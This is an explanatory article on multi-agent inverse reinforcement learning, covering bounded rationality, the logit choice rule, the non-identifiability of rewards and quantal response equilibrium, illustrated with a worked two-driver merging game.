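# Inferring what people value from how they interact: multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning with models of bounded rationality

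## What does it mean to infer rewards from people who interact?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. The agent can be a person, an animal or a program. Arora and Doshi (2018), in a survey of the field, describe the task as modelling another agent's preferences from its behaviour, which spares a designer from writing those preferences by hand. Multi-agent IRL extends the idea to agents who affect one another, such as drivers on a shared road. This is harder because what each driver does depends partly on what that driver expects from the others. Someone who slows down before a junction may be cautious by temperament, or may have decided that the oncoming car isn't going to stop. Slowing down fits both explanations, so an observer can't tell from that alone how much the driver cares about safety.

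### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function, written r, gives each situation or action a number for how good it is for the agent. The reward function for chess is easy to write down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) uses the example of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or "state".

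Actions can affect later rewards, so the agent has to weigh rewards that arrive at different times. Researchers usually handle this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. They multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1 now. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of these discounted rewards.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) reversed the problem by looking for the reward function given behaviour assumed to be optimal. They suggested that a machine could use this to learn a skill from someone who already has it, and that a scientist could use it to find out what a natural system is optimising. Two of their three algorithms require the agent's entire policy. The third works from a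 finite set of observed trajectories (sequences of states and actions), which is closer to what a real observer has.

Ng and Russell also ran into a problem that the field still has, which is that many reward functions usually make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, so it fits any behaviour. Their heuristic was to prefer, among the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This is a sensible way to break ties, but it doesn't guarantee finding the agent's real reward.

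Despite this trouble, there is reason to infer a reward rather than simply copy the behaviour. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual argument that a reward function is a more compact and more transferable description of a task than a list of what someone did. Rawat and Rust, who compare IRL with an older line of work in economics on the same problem, give an example. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied little, so past records, and any model that only copies them, can't show what Danes would do if it fell. A team of economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to predict what would happen under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars, together with a higher one on petrol, would leave most citizens better off while raising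 revenue and cutting carbon dioxide emissions.

IRL also works at scale. In what Rawat and Rust believe to be its largest published application, a team used data from 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. In this function, traffic is a property of a route, like distance, hills and scenery, even though it consists of other people who are also making choices.

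### Two drivers at a merge

The standard model for several agents acting over time is the Markov game. It has a set of states and, for each agent, a set of actions and a reward function. The next state depends, possibly with some randomness, on the current state and everyone's actions. Each agent's reward can also depend on everyone's actions.

When rewards depend on other people's actions, the best policy depends on them too. A way of driving that works well among timid drivers could be fatal among reckless ones. Game theorists call a policy a best response if it is optimal given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to all the others, so no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. It is the most common example of a solution concept, a rule for which combinations of policies count as reasonable play. Yu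 and colleagues state that IRL in this setting must replace the single-agent notion of optimality with some equilibrium concept before inference can begin.

Suppose drivers A and B meet where two lanes merge, and each either goes or yields. In the payoffs below, c is the driver's own loss from a collision, which can differ between A and B.

| This driver | The other yields | The other goes |
|---|---|---|
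| Yields | 0 | 0 |
| Goes | 1 | −c |

This is about as simple as a Markov game gets, with one state and one step. Suppose that A believes B will go with probability q. Going then earns A a reward of 1 with probability 1 − q and a reward of −c with probability q, so

value of going = (1 − q) − qc = 1 − q(1 + c),

while yielding is always worth 0. A's best response is to go if q is below 1/(1 + c) and to yield if q is above it. If a collision costs A 4, for instance, the threshold is 0.2, and A should go only when B seems likely to go in fewer than one meeting in five.

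If c is positive for both drivers, the game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always goes and the other always yields. In the third, both drivers randomise, each going with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between going and yielding.

An observer watches many meetings and sees A go in 73% of them and B in 40%. The observer's task is to infer c for each driver.

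Both drivers sometimes go and sometimes yield, which rules out the two equilibria where one driver always goes and the other always yields. A more basic obstacle is that A's choice depends on q as well as c, as the formula for the value of going shows. A driver who often goes may hardly mind a collision, or may mind very much but expect B to yield nearly every time. The observer can count how often B goes, but the count doesn't test the assumption that A reasons with that frequency.

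Every method in this field has to make some such assumption. *DIML* (2026), a paper on a related problem, describes multi-agent IRL as inferring agents' reward functions in Markov games under specific solution concepts. The choice of concept matters because a wrong one can yield a confident but wrong estimate of c. In the problem *DIML* studies, the unknown is a shared mechanism that turns everyone's actions into payoffs, which at the merge would be something like a hidden scheme of tolls and fines. In multi-agent IRL, the game is taken as fixed and the aim is to infer what each driver privately cares about.

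### Noise, bias and the logit choice rule

Nash equilibrium requires each of the two drivers to anticipate the other correctly, work out the best response and carry it out every time. The economist Herbert Simon objected to this kind of requirement in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He described the "economic man" of standard theory as someone with extensive knowledge of his surroundings, stable preferences and enough skill in computation to find the best available option. Simon wanted to replace him with a chooser whose rationality fits the information and computing capacity that people actually have. He named game-theoretic models as an example of the ideal that real people can only crudely approximate. This idea is called bounded rationality. It means that decision-making is limited by knowledge, time, attention or computing power, so choices fall short of the best available.

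Simon used chess to gauge how large the shortfall must be. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10^24 legal continuations, far more than anyone examines. In the two positions he tried, a player who looked for a clearly winning position, and then for a move that seemed to lead there, could manage by examining fewer than 100 lines. Simon also described a man selling a house who considers $15,000 acceptable. If offers arrive one at a time, he may take the first that is at least that high. An observer who assumed that he had weighed every possible offer would wrongly conclude that he did not care about getting a higher price.

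An observer needs to distinguish two kinds of human error. Bergerson (2021), in a review of multi-agent IRL, separates noise, which is random variation in behaviour, from bias, which is systematic variation. A merging driver who misjudges the speed of approaching cars, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, is noisy. A driver who always underestimates how likely the other car is to go is biased. With enough meetings, an observer can get a good idea of how erratic the first driver is. But more meetings of the same kind won't expose the second driver's error, because that driver goes exactly as often as one who sees the danger correctly and minds it less.

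For noise there is a standard model, the logit choice rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality. Let Q(a) be the value that the agent expects from action a. The rule makes the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a) = exp(β·Q(a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β is the rationality coefficient, and it controls how strongly choices follow value. Yu and colleagues describe the two limits. As β falls to 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows without bound the agent always picks the best response.

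If going is worth 0.5 to a driver and yielding is worth 0, then with β = 2 the exponentials are e^1 ≈ 2.72 for going and e^0 = 1 for yielding, so the driver goes with probability 2.72/3.72, or about 73%. With β = 10, the same driver would go more than 99% of the time. Under this rule, errors that lose more reward are also rarer. If going were worth −2 instead, the driver with β = 2 would still go in some meetings, but in less than 2% of them.

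The 73% matches driver A, which makes it tempting to read off that going is worth 0.5 to A. That would be too quick. A driver with β = 1 who values going at 1 would produce the same 73%, since only the product of β and the difference in value enters the formula. For A that product is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. For B it is ln(0.40/0.60), or about −0.4, so to B yielding looks slightly better. Putting A's figure together with the value of going gives

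β · (1 − q(1 + c)) ≈ 1.

This is one equation with three unknowns: how consistent A is, what A expects of B, and how much A wants to avoid a collision. Multi-agent IRL is largely a set of methods for constraining the first two so that the third can be estimated. One of them, quantal response equilibrium, assumes that both drivers choose noisily and that each knows how noisily the other chooses.

There is a question about what the randomness in the logit rule stands for, and I don't think the name "rationality coefficient" settles it.

 

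Rawat and Rust trace the rule to the economics of discrete choice, which assumes the person makes no mistakes. Each action has an extra component of reward that the person can see but the observer can't. For example, the driver may be late today or have a child asleep in the back. The person picks the action with the highest total reward. If the hidden components follow the Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-shaped curve, the choices look random to the observer, with exactly the logit probabilities. The IRL literature derives the same formula by adding a bonus to the reward for keeping one's choices random. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why people would want this. They also point to a derivation in which the randomness reflects the effort of gathering information before choosing. This explanation is the closest of the three to Simon's view.

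All three readings fit A's record equally well but imply different things about A's values. If the 27% of meetings in which A yields are slips, someone who wants to serve A's interests should disregard them, but if A had good reasons to yield, any account of what A cares about should include those meetings. The rule also doesn't help with bias, because it adds randomness to choices based on what the agent takes the values to be, even when the agent is consistently wrong about them.

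### Why alignment researchers took up the problem

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that do what people want, and one long-standing worry is that people are bad at writing down what they want. A robot that cleans tables needs a reward function for a clean table, and it is hard to write one that doesn't also reward, for instance, sweeping the plates onto the floor. Researchers call this problem reward misspecification, and it gets worse with more agents. Yu and colleagues note that different agents may have completely different goals, so tuning rewards by hand gets harder with each added agent. In *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025) add that the environment becomes less stable and the variance grows with the number of agents, which widens the gap between the objective a system learns and the one its designers intended.

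The other reason to study interaction is that some values show only when other people are present. A driver alone on an empty road reveals a taste for speed or comfort, but not whether they mind delaying or frightening someone else. A system that learned only from solitary behaviour would have little evidence about fairness or consideration, which are a good part of what people mean by values. The merge has this social side too, although c does not separate A's fear of being hurt from any concern A has for B.

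In 2018, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, granted $100,000 for this line of research to Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford. The grant was one of the smallest of the ten listed in Conn (2018), *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, which were paid for by a donation from Elon Musk. In his abstract, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ermon explains that rewards for several agents are difficult to design because they have to balance individual gain against overall social utility. He proposed to learn from human demonstrations instead. He aimed to imitate observed human interactions, recover explicit rewards that explain strategic behaviour, keep the techniques interpretable and deal with irrational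 agents. His 2019 paper with Yu and Song pursues two of these aims directly, by recovering rewards from interacting agents and allowing for their bounded rationality.

Sage Bergerson's 2021 review, *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identifies two problems. Individuals reason imperfectly, and the equilibrium concepts researchers use to model how they interact are unrealistic. For the first problem, Bergerson recommends modelling specific biases and heuristics rather than treating every departure from the best choice as noise. For the second, the review favours a solution concept that is more general than Nash equilibrium and also recursive, so that the model of one agent includes how that agent thinks about the others. The evidence for the first recommendation comes partly from successes with single agents and partly from promising multi-agent results with a "theory of mind" approach,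 in which agents attribute beliefs and goals to one another. *DIML* cites a later extension of this approach, a 2023 method by Wu and colleagues that drops the assumption that agents know each other's goals from the start.

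## Why does a wrong account of human reasoning give a wrong reward?

At the merge, driver A's record gave one equation with three unknowns: the rationality coefficient β, the probability q with which A expects B to go, and A's collision cost c. Suppose the observer somehow knows that β is 4. Since A goes in 73% of meetings, going must be worth about 0.25 more to A than yielding, so

1 − q(1 + c) ≈ 0.25, which gives c ≈ 0.75/q − 1.

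If A expects B to yield 90% of the time, q is 0.1 and c is about 6.5. If A expects B to yield only half the time, q is 0.5 and c is about 0.5. A's behaviour and β are the same in both cases, so the thirteenfold difference comes entirely from what the observer assumes A expects. Observing more meetings wouldn't help the observer choose between the two accounts, because both predict the same 73%.

Using B's actual frequency of going, 40%, gives a c of about 0.9, but that is right only if A has judged B correctly.

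### Any reward fits any behaviour

The problem is much more general than the merge, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function R paired with a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, mistakes and biases. For A, it would include the expectation about B. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows π perfectly in every situation, so watching for longer would reveal nothing more.

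Even so, every possible reward function fits, because any R reproduces the behaviour exactly when paired with a planner that ignores R and always returns π. A could want collisions, or care only about the colour of B's car, and such a planner would still send A through the merge in 73% of meetings.

An unknown planner makes the ambiguity worse than the one Ng and Russell found in 2000. Some of their ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change what a person prefers, and an observer can remove much of the rest by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. When the planner is unknown too, watching the person in more environments may not help. The possible loss is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy a machine adopts on the person's behalf, there is a reward function under which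 that policy's loss is at least half the largest loss any policy could cause.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't lead an observer to the right pair of planner and reward. This answers the objection that planners which ignore the reward are contrived, so a preference for simplicity would rule them out. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

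1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward that fit can compute the policy by applying one to the other. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. In one, the person wants nothing and simply follows π. In another, the person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and greedily collects it.
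3. Flipping the sign of the reward, and having the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. If A dislikes collisions and is fairly good at avoiding them, then an equally simple account has A seeking collisions and being fairly good at thwarting that wish.
4. The account that a sensible person would give is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which biases A has, how strong they are and when they operate.

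Steps 1 to 3 hold for any programming language in which operations such as flipping a sign take little code. Someone could design a language that gives the true pair a one-character name, but only if they already knew the true pair. Step 4 is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of that bias would need separate numbers for each product. They add that people in different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. This evidence makes the conjecture plausible, but the case against simplicity doesn't depend on it, because an observer who can't tell a reward from its exact opposite already has a serious problem.

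### What can break the tie?

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so they must share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and suggest finding a minimal set that would make it possible to infer the rest from data.

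Another possible source of evidence is how someone reached a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet with a hand that only two particular cards could beat. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident play that he holds the winning cards. The two rewards are exact opposites, but the call fits both because Alice's beliefs about Bob's hand also differ. Her decision procedure would distinguish the two cases, since she relies on the cards in the first and on Bob's behaviour in the second. But reading that procedure from a human brain requires knowing what the brain's signals represent, so this evidence needs interpretation too.

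It would be easier to watch Alice in a game where she knows Bob's hand. The same idea works at the merge. If A can see that B has stopped, q is 0 and c drops out of the formula, so the observer can work out β from how often A goes. If A then faces a driver who A knows goes half the time, the observer can work out c. But this only works if A reasons the same way both times.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) made that requirement explicit in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They assume that a person plans the same way in sufficiently similar tasks. That assumption alone still allows the sign flip from step 3, so they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the person's reward in some of the tasks.

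### Tests with one agent at a time

The best-known tests date from 2015 to 2021 and involve a single decision-maker. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers preferences together with biases and false beliefs. It observes agents walking around a small grid looking for lunch. Some agents discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, dividing a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is a constant. Their preferences can therefore reverse as a reward gets closer. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee the reversal, so it sets off for the vegetarian cafe but stops at a donut shop on the way. A "sophisticated" agent foresees it and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The program starts with a range of possible preferences, beliefs, noise levels and discount rates, then uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations best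 explain the route.

Modeling an agent's biases can reverse the preference inferred from its choices. In one test, the agent ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once, by the long route. Counting choices suggests a preference for donuts. A model without time inconsistency gave the same result and could explain the cafe visit only as noise. The full model, which included time inconsistency, gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed. This is weak support, because with a margin of error of 7 points the result is compatible with an even split. The comparison also shows only whether the model's inferences match those of human observers, who could be wrong themselves.

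Evans and colleagues chose the possible biases in advance, whereas Shah and colleagues wanted a program to learn them. They trained a neural network to imitate the agent's planner, then searched for the reward that made the network best reproduce the agent's behaviour. They tested the method on simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares, using 8,000 demonstrations. The twelve types of agent were an optimal one, five with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each. They scored each inferred reward by how much true reward an optimal planner would earn by pursuing it, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

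| How the program modelled the agent | Average over all twelve | Optimal agent | Noisy agent without other biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, assumed optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Neural network, assumed to follow the logit rule | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Neural network, learned with some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Neural network, learned with no rewards known | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
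| Exact planning, assumed near-optimal | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. When no rewards were known, it worked only because the network started out imitating an optimal agent. Without that start, the average fell to 2.6%, as one would expect from the sign-flip argument.

Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about their method because the neural network's inaccuracy seemed to outweigh the benefit of learning the biases. Their comparison used an optimal agent, for which exact planning scored 98.1%. The full results look better for learning. Exact planning beat the network trained with known rewards on all six noise-free agents, but it did worse on five of the six noisy ones, often by a wide margin. Real people are noisy, so the results for noisy agents seem more relevant.

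*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) applies supervised learning to behaviour that may be suboptimal in arbitrary ways. Supervised learning needs training examples with known answers, so some knowledge of what people want still has to come from elsewhere.

### When irrationality helps

Mistakes can also make it easier to infer what a person values. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of departure from rational planning, including noise, optimism and short-sightedness. They ran exact Bayesian inference on 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible rewards. For every kind except one modelled on loss aversion, at least one strength of the bias led to better inference than rational behaviour did, if the observer had the correct model of the bias.

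The merge shows why this can happen. If A were perfectly rational and went every time, the observer would learn only that going is better for A. Because A's choices are noisy, the observer can also learn something from the 73% about how much better going is.

Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated driving task with four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their reward. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead did the same unless their reward put a large weight on speed, which led them to go off the road to overtake. Inference from the three-step drivers' behavior gave the true reward a probability of about 50% (a geometric average, calculated from the reported log loss). Inference from the seven-step drivers' behavior gave it 25%, which is no better than guessing among the four.

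These gains depend on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues applied the logit rule to agents with other biases, the inferred reward could be worse than the observer's initial guess. But the model didn't have to be exact. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength still gave better results than the logit rule. For short-sighted agents, even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness did. These results come from simulations, because with real people the researchers would have had no independent record of the true reward to check against.

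### How wrong can the model be?

No model of human reasoning will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that it does under some conditions but not others. They quantify the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

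Their negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any dataset and assumed model, a person could behave arbitrarily close to the model and yet have a reward far from the inferred one. The squared error between that person's reward and the inferred one exceeds half the largest squared error possible between any two candidate rewards. The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions in the dataset, which isn't how human biases work.

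Their positive result excludes such cases by requiring the true and assumed policies to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that making an option more rewarding never makes a person turn away from it. Under this condition,

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/k) × average model error,

where k is larger the more strongly the condition holds. Improving the model therefore tightens the limit on the reward error. Hong and colleagues report that small model errors also produced small reward errors in grid tasks and in the game Lunar Lander, both with simulated biases and with a bias that they estimated from human players. They acknowledge, though, that a simple navigation problem can violate the condition.

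Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* concludes that very mild errors in the standard models, including optimality and the logit rule, can lead to very large errors in the reward. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), set out to find exactly which errors each model can tolerate. Whether the more optimistic view is justified depends largely on whether people's departures from the model meet Hong and colleagues' condition, which a theorem can't settle.

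In any case, the positive result gives little reassurance at the merge, because a good fit to the data doesn't show that the model error is small. Suppose A's true c is 6.5 and A expects B to go 10% of the time. An observer who knew c but wrongly put A's expectation at 50% would predict that A goes about once in 60,000 meetings. A actually goes in 73% of them, so the model error is large. But the observer doesn't know c, and can still fit the data perfectly by estimating c as 0.5.

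Some errors do less harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a wrong β only rescales the reward. If the person's β is twice what the observer assumes, every inferred reward is twice as large and the preferences stay the same. This holds only if the observer can rescale all the rewards together. In the merging game, the payoff for going first is fixed at 1, so a wrong β distorts the estimate of c. With q at 0.4, assuming a β of 2 instead of 4 lowers that estimate from about 0.9 to 0.25.

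Other errors can rule out the true reward. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) describes a ship's captain who values three ports at 10, 5 and 1, and shark-infested water at −100. The direct route to the best port passes close to the sharks. Under mental strain, the captain is likely to make mistakes, and so heads for the second-best port by a route that leaves room for them. Standard IRL assumes that the captain is following the best possible policy. Under that assumption, the true reward doesn't fit the captain's behaviour, so even unlimited data can't recover it.

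*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several earlier models of human error, including that of Evans and colleagues, are limited by their assumption that a person's policy stays the same over time. It studies people who are still learning. A driver who is new to a junction, for example, has to learn how the other drivers behave, among other things.

### What other people add

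The agents in Evans and colleagues' grid could be wrong about whether a noodle shop was open. Driver A can likewise be wrong about driver B, but this is harder for the observer to model because B also forms expectations about A and may change course in response to A. The observer needs a model of what each driver expects the other to expect. The quantal level-k model, for instance, limits how many steps of this reasoning a person takes.

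People also respond to errors that others actually make. Suppose another driver has a β of 4 and a true collision cost of 2. If the other cars are careful and go in only 10% of meetings, this driver goes about 94% of the time. If carelessness raises their rate to 25%, and the driver knows it, the driver's own rate falls to 73%. An observer who still models the other cars as careful would mistake this response for a greater fear of collisions and put the collision cost at 6.5, more than three times its true value.

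Bergerson argues in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that departures from optimal play can amplify one another when several different people interact. The review describes a simulated experiment in which two agents jointly control a ball on a beam. Researchers added measurement noise and tried to recover each agent's costs. The estimates held up when the agents cooperated to minimise a shared cost. When each agent minimised its own costs and the method assumed a Nash equilibrium, the estimates deteriorated once the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 20 decibels, which means the noise had more than a hundredth of the signal's power. The agents played as the method assumed, so the experiment did not test how much human errors would worsen the estimates.

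### Assuming a Nash equilibrium

The traditional approach is to assume that the drivers' expectations of each other form a Nash equilibrium. At the merge, only the equilibrium in which both drivers randomise fits the record. B's rate of 40% must then leave A indifferent, so 1/(1 + c) = 0.4 and A's collision cost, c, is 1.5. The same calculation with A's rate of 73% gives B a collision cost of about 0.37.

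The estimate of A's cost comes entirely from B's behaviour. If A started going more often and B didn't change, the observer would revise B's cost, not A's. This follows from the definition of the equilibrium, but it's a strange way to learn what A cares about. If the drivers instead choose noisily, with a β of 4 and correct expectations about each other's behaviour, the same frequencies imply costs of about 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B.

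A method based on Nash equilibrium can recover rewards almost perfectly from simulated agents who play that equilibrium without noise. This test checks the mathematics and the code, but it is poor evidence that the method works on people, because the researcher built the agents to play as the method assumes and people may not play that way.

Bergerson considers Nash equilibrium unrealistic for people, and also objects that it gives no way to choose between equilibria when a game has several. The laboratory evidence in the review includes the Allais paradox, which involves no opponent. Offered $1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, most people take the certain million. Offered an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, most choose the $5 million gamble. The second pair is the first with an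 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so someone who maximises expected utility would choose the same way both times. Nash equilibrium normally assumes that players maximise expected utility, so the paradox is evidence against that assumption, though it doesn't show how people play against each other.

Bergerson recommends several alternatives, including correlated equilibrium, which allows players to coordinate through a shared signal. The usual example is a traffic light, where neither driver can gain by disobeying while the other obeys. Applied to the merge, this assumption allows more patterns of behavior than Nash equilibrium, but the observer learns less about the drivers. A goes in 73% of meetings and B in 40%, so both must go in at least 13%. Suppose the figure is exactly 13%. When A gets the signal to go, B also goes about 18% of the time, and A has reason to obey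 as long as c is no more than about 4.6. When A gets the signal to yield, B always goes, so A should obey for any positive c. The observer can conclude only that A's collision cost is between 0 and about 4.6.

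## How can random mistakes be built into an equilibrium and then inverted?

Under correlated equilibrium, the observer at the merge could only place driver A's collision cost between 0 and about 4.6. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) assumes that both drivers choose noisily and allow for each other's noise. If the observer is willing to fix β, QRE gives a single collision cost for each driver. McKelvey and Palfrey proposed QRE in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995) to bring statistical models of individual choice into game theory.

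### Correct expectations, imperfect choices

The formal definition, as Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, restate it, goes as follows. Let p stand for the probabilities with which all the players choose their actions, and let Q(p) be the rewards that they expect from each action when the others follow p. As in the economists' account of the logit rule, a random disturbance, here zero on average, shifts the value of each action before the player picks the best. The disturbances therefore turn expected rewards into choice probabilities, through a function σ. A QRE is any p* for which

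p* = σ(Q(p*)).

In other words, when everyone responds noisily to p*, the responses reproduce p*. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that every finite game has at least one such p*. If the disturbances are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, σ is the logit rule. At the merge the condition then becomes a pair of equations,

p_A = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(1 − p_B(1 + c_A)))),

p_B = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(1 − p_A(1 + c_B)))),

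where p_A is the probability that A goes, c_A is A's collision cost, and likewise for B.

QRE keeps Nash equilibrium's requirement that players' expectations be correct, but drops the requirement that they choose perfectly. A may make a mistake in any particular meeting, but A knows that B goes 40% of the time. Every action has a nonzero probability, even one that is clearly worse than the best. As β grows, the equilibria approach Nash equilibria.

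A little noise can still have a large effect, because players respond to one another's noise. Goeree and colleagues note that in some versions of a game called the traveler's dilemma, everyone makes the lowest possible choice in the Nash equilibrium, while almost everyone chooses at the top of the range in the logit QRE.

### A bonus for randomness

The logit rule also comes out of a maximisation problem. Suppose that a player chooses the probabilities p(a) to maximise

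Σ p(a)·Q(a) + (1/β)·H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p(a)·ln p(a).

H is the entropy of the choice, which is 0 when the player always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so Q(a) − (1/β)(ln p(a) + 1) must be the same for every action. Solving for p(a) makes it proportional to exp(β·Q(a)), which is the logit rule.

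When β is 4, going is worth about 0.25 more to A than yielding. Always going scores 0.25 on this objective. Tossing a coin scores 0.30, because the entropy bonus is larger than the lost reward. The maximum is 0.33, which A reaches by going 73% of the time.

In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) use this form to explain why noisy equilibria are easier to compute with. A tiny shift in the estimated payoffs can change a Nash equilibrium abruptly, but they prove that a risk-averse variant of QRE changes smoothly. This smoothness also helps with inference, because many algorithms improve a reward estimate in small steps and have to compute how each step changes behaviour.

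### Working backwards at the merge

To invert the equations, the observer needs to know what each driver expects the other to do. QRE assumes that these expectations are correct, so the observer can use the other driver's observed choice frequency in their place. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that researchers can usually observe this frequency directly. We start with driver A, using β = 4.

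1. A's rate of 73% puts β times the value of going at ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 0.99, so going is worth about 0.25.
2. B goes in 40% of meetings, so q = 0.4 and the value of going is 1 − 0.4(1 + c) = 0.6 − 0.4c.
3. Setting 0.6 − 0.4c = 0.25 gives c ≈ 0.88.

For B, ln(0.40/0.60) ≈ −0.41, so going is worth about −0.10. The other driver goes 73% of the time, so the value of going to B is 0.27 − 0.73c. Setting this equal to −0.10 gives c ≈ 0.51. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) uses the same two conditions as the basis of a method for inferring people's preferences from repeated play.

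A's own choices now count as evidence about A. If A went in 80% of meetings and B's rate stayed the same, the estimate of A's cost would fall to about 0.63, whereas under Nash equilibrium it wouldn't change.

The price is that the answer depends on β.

| Assumed β | A's collision cost | B's collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.43 |
| No limit (Nash) | 1.50 | 0.37 |

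Even which driver appears more careful depends on the choice of β. B does when β is below about 2.7, and A does when it is above that. Below about 1.7, A's cost turns negative, which would mean A likes collisions. An observer could rule that out by common sense, but two frequencies aren't enough to determine both costs and β.

### When there is more than one equilibrium

Going backwards took a few lines of arithmetic. Going forwards, from costs to behaviour, turns out to be less tidy. With β = 4 and costs of 0.88 and 0.51, the merge has three quantal response equilibria:

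- A goes 94% of the time and B 15%.
- A goes 73% of the time and B 40%.
- A goes 3% of the time and B 98%.

The observed record is the middle equilibrium, which is unstable. If A's rate rises by one point to 74%, B's noisy response is to go slightly less often, about 38.6% of the time, and A's response to that is to go 75.1% of the time. Drivers who kept adjusting to each other would drift away from the record. Raising A's collision cost from 0.88 to 0.98 also moves the middle equilibrium in the wrong direction, to a point where A goes more often, about 76% of the time. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) describes the same oddity in a game where two people choose how much effort to put into a joint task. At that game's middle equilibrium, lowering the cost of effort makes high effort less likely.

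An observer should therefore be suspicious of the estimates at the merge, even though the arithmetic is right. The record may mix two stable patterns. Suppose the true costs are 0.88 and 0.51, and the drivers follow the first pattern in 76% of meetings and the third in the rest. A then goes 73% of the time overall and B 35%. Inverting those averages gives costs of about 1.15 and 0.6, because the inversion assumes that each driver responded to the other's average behavior, when each was responding to the other's behavior in one of the two patterns.

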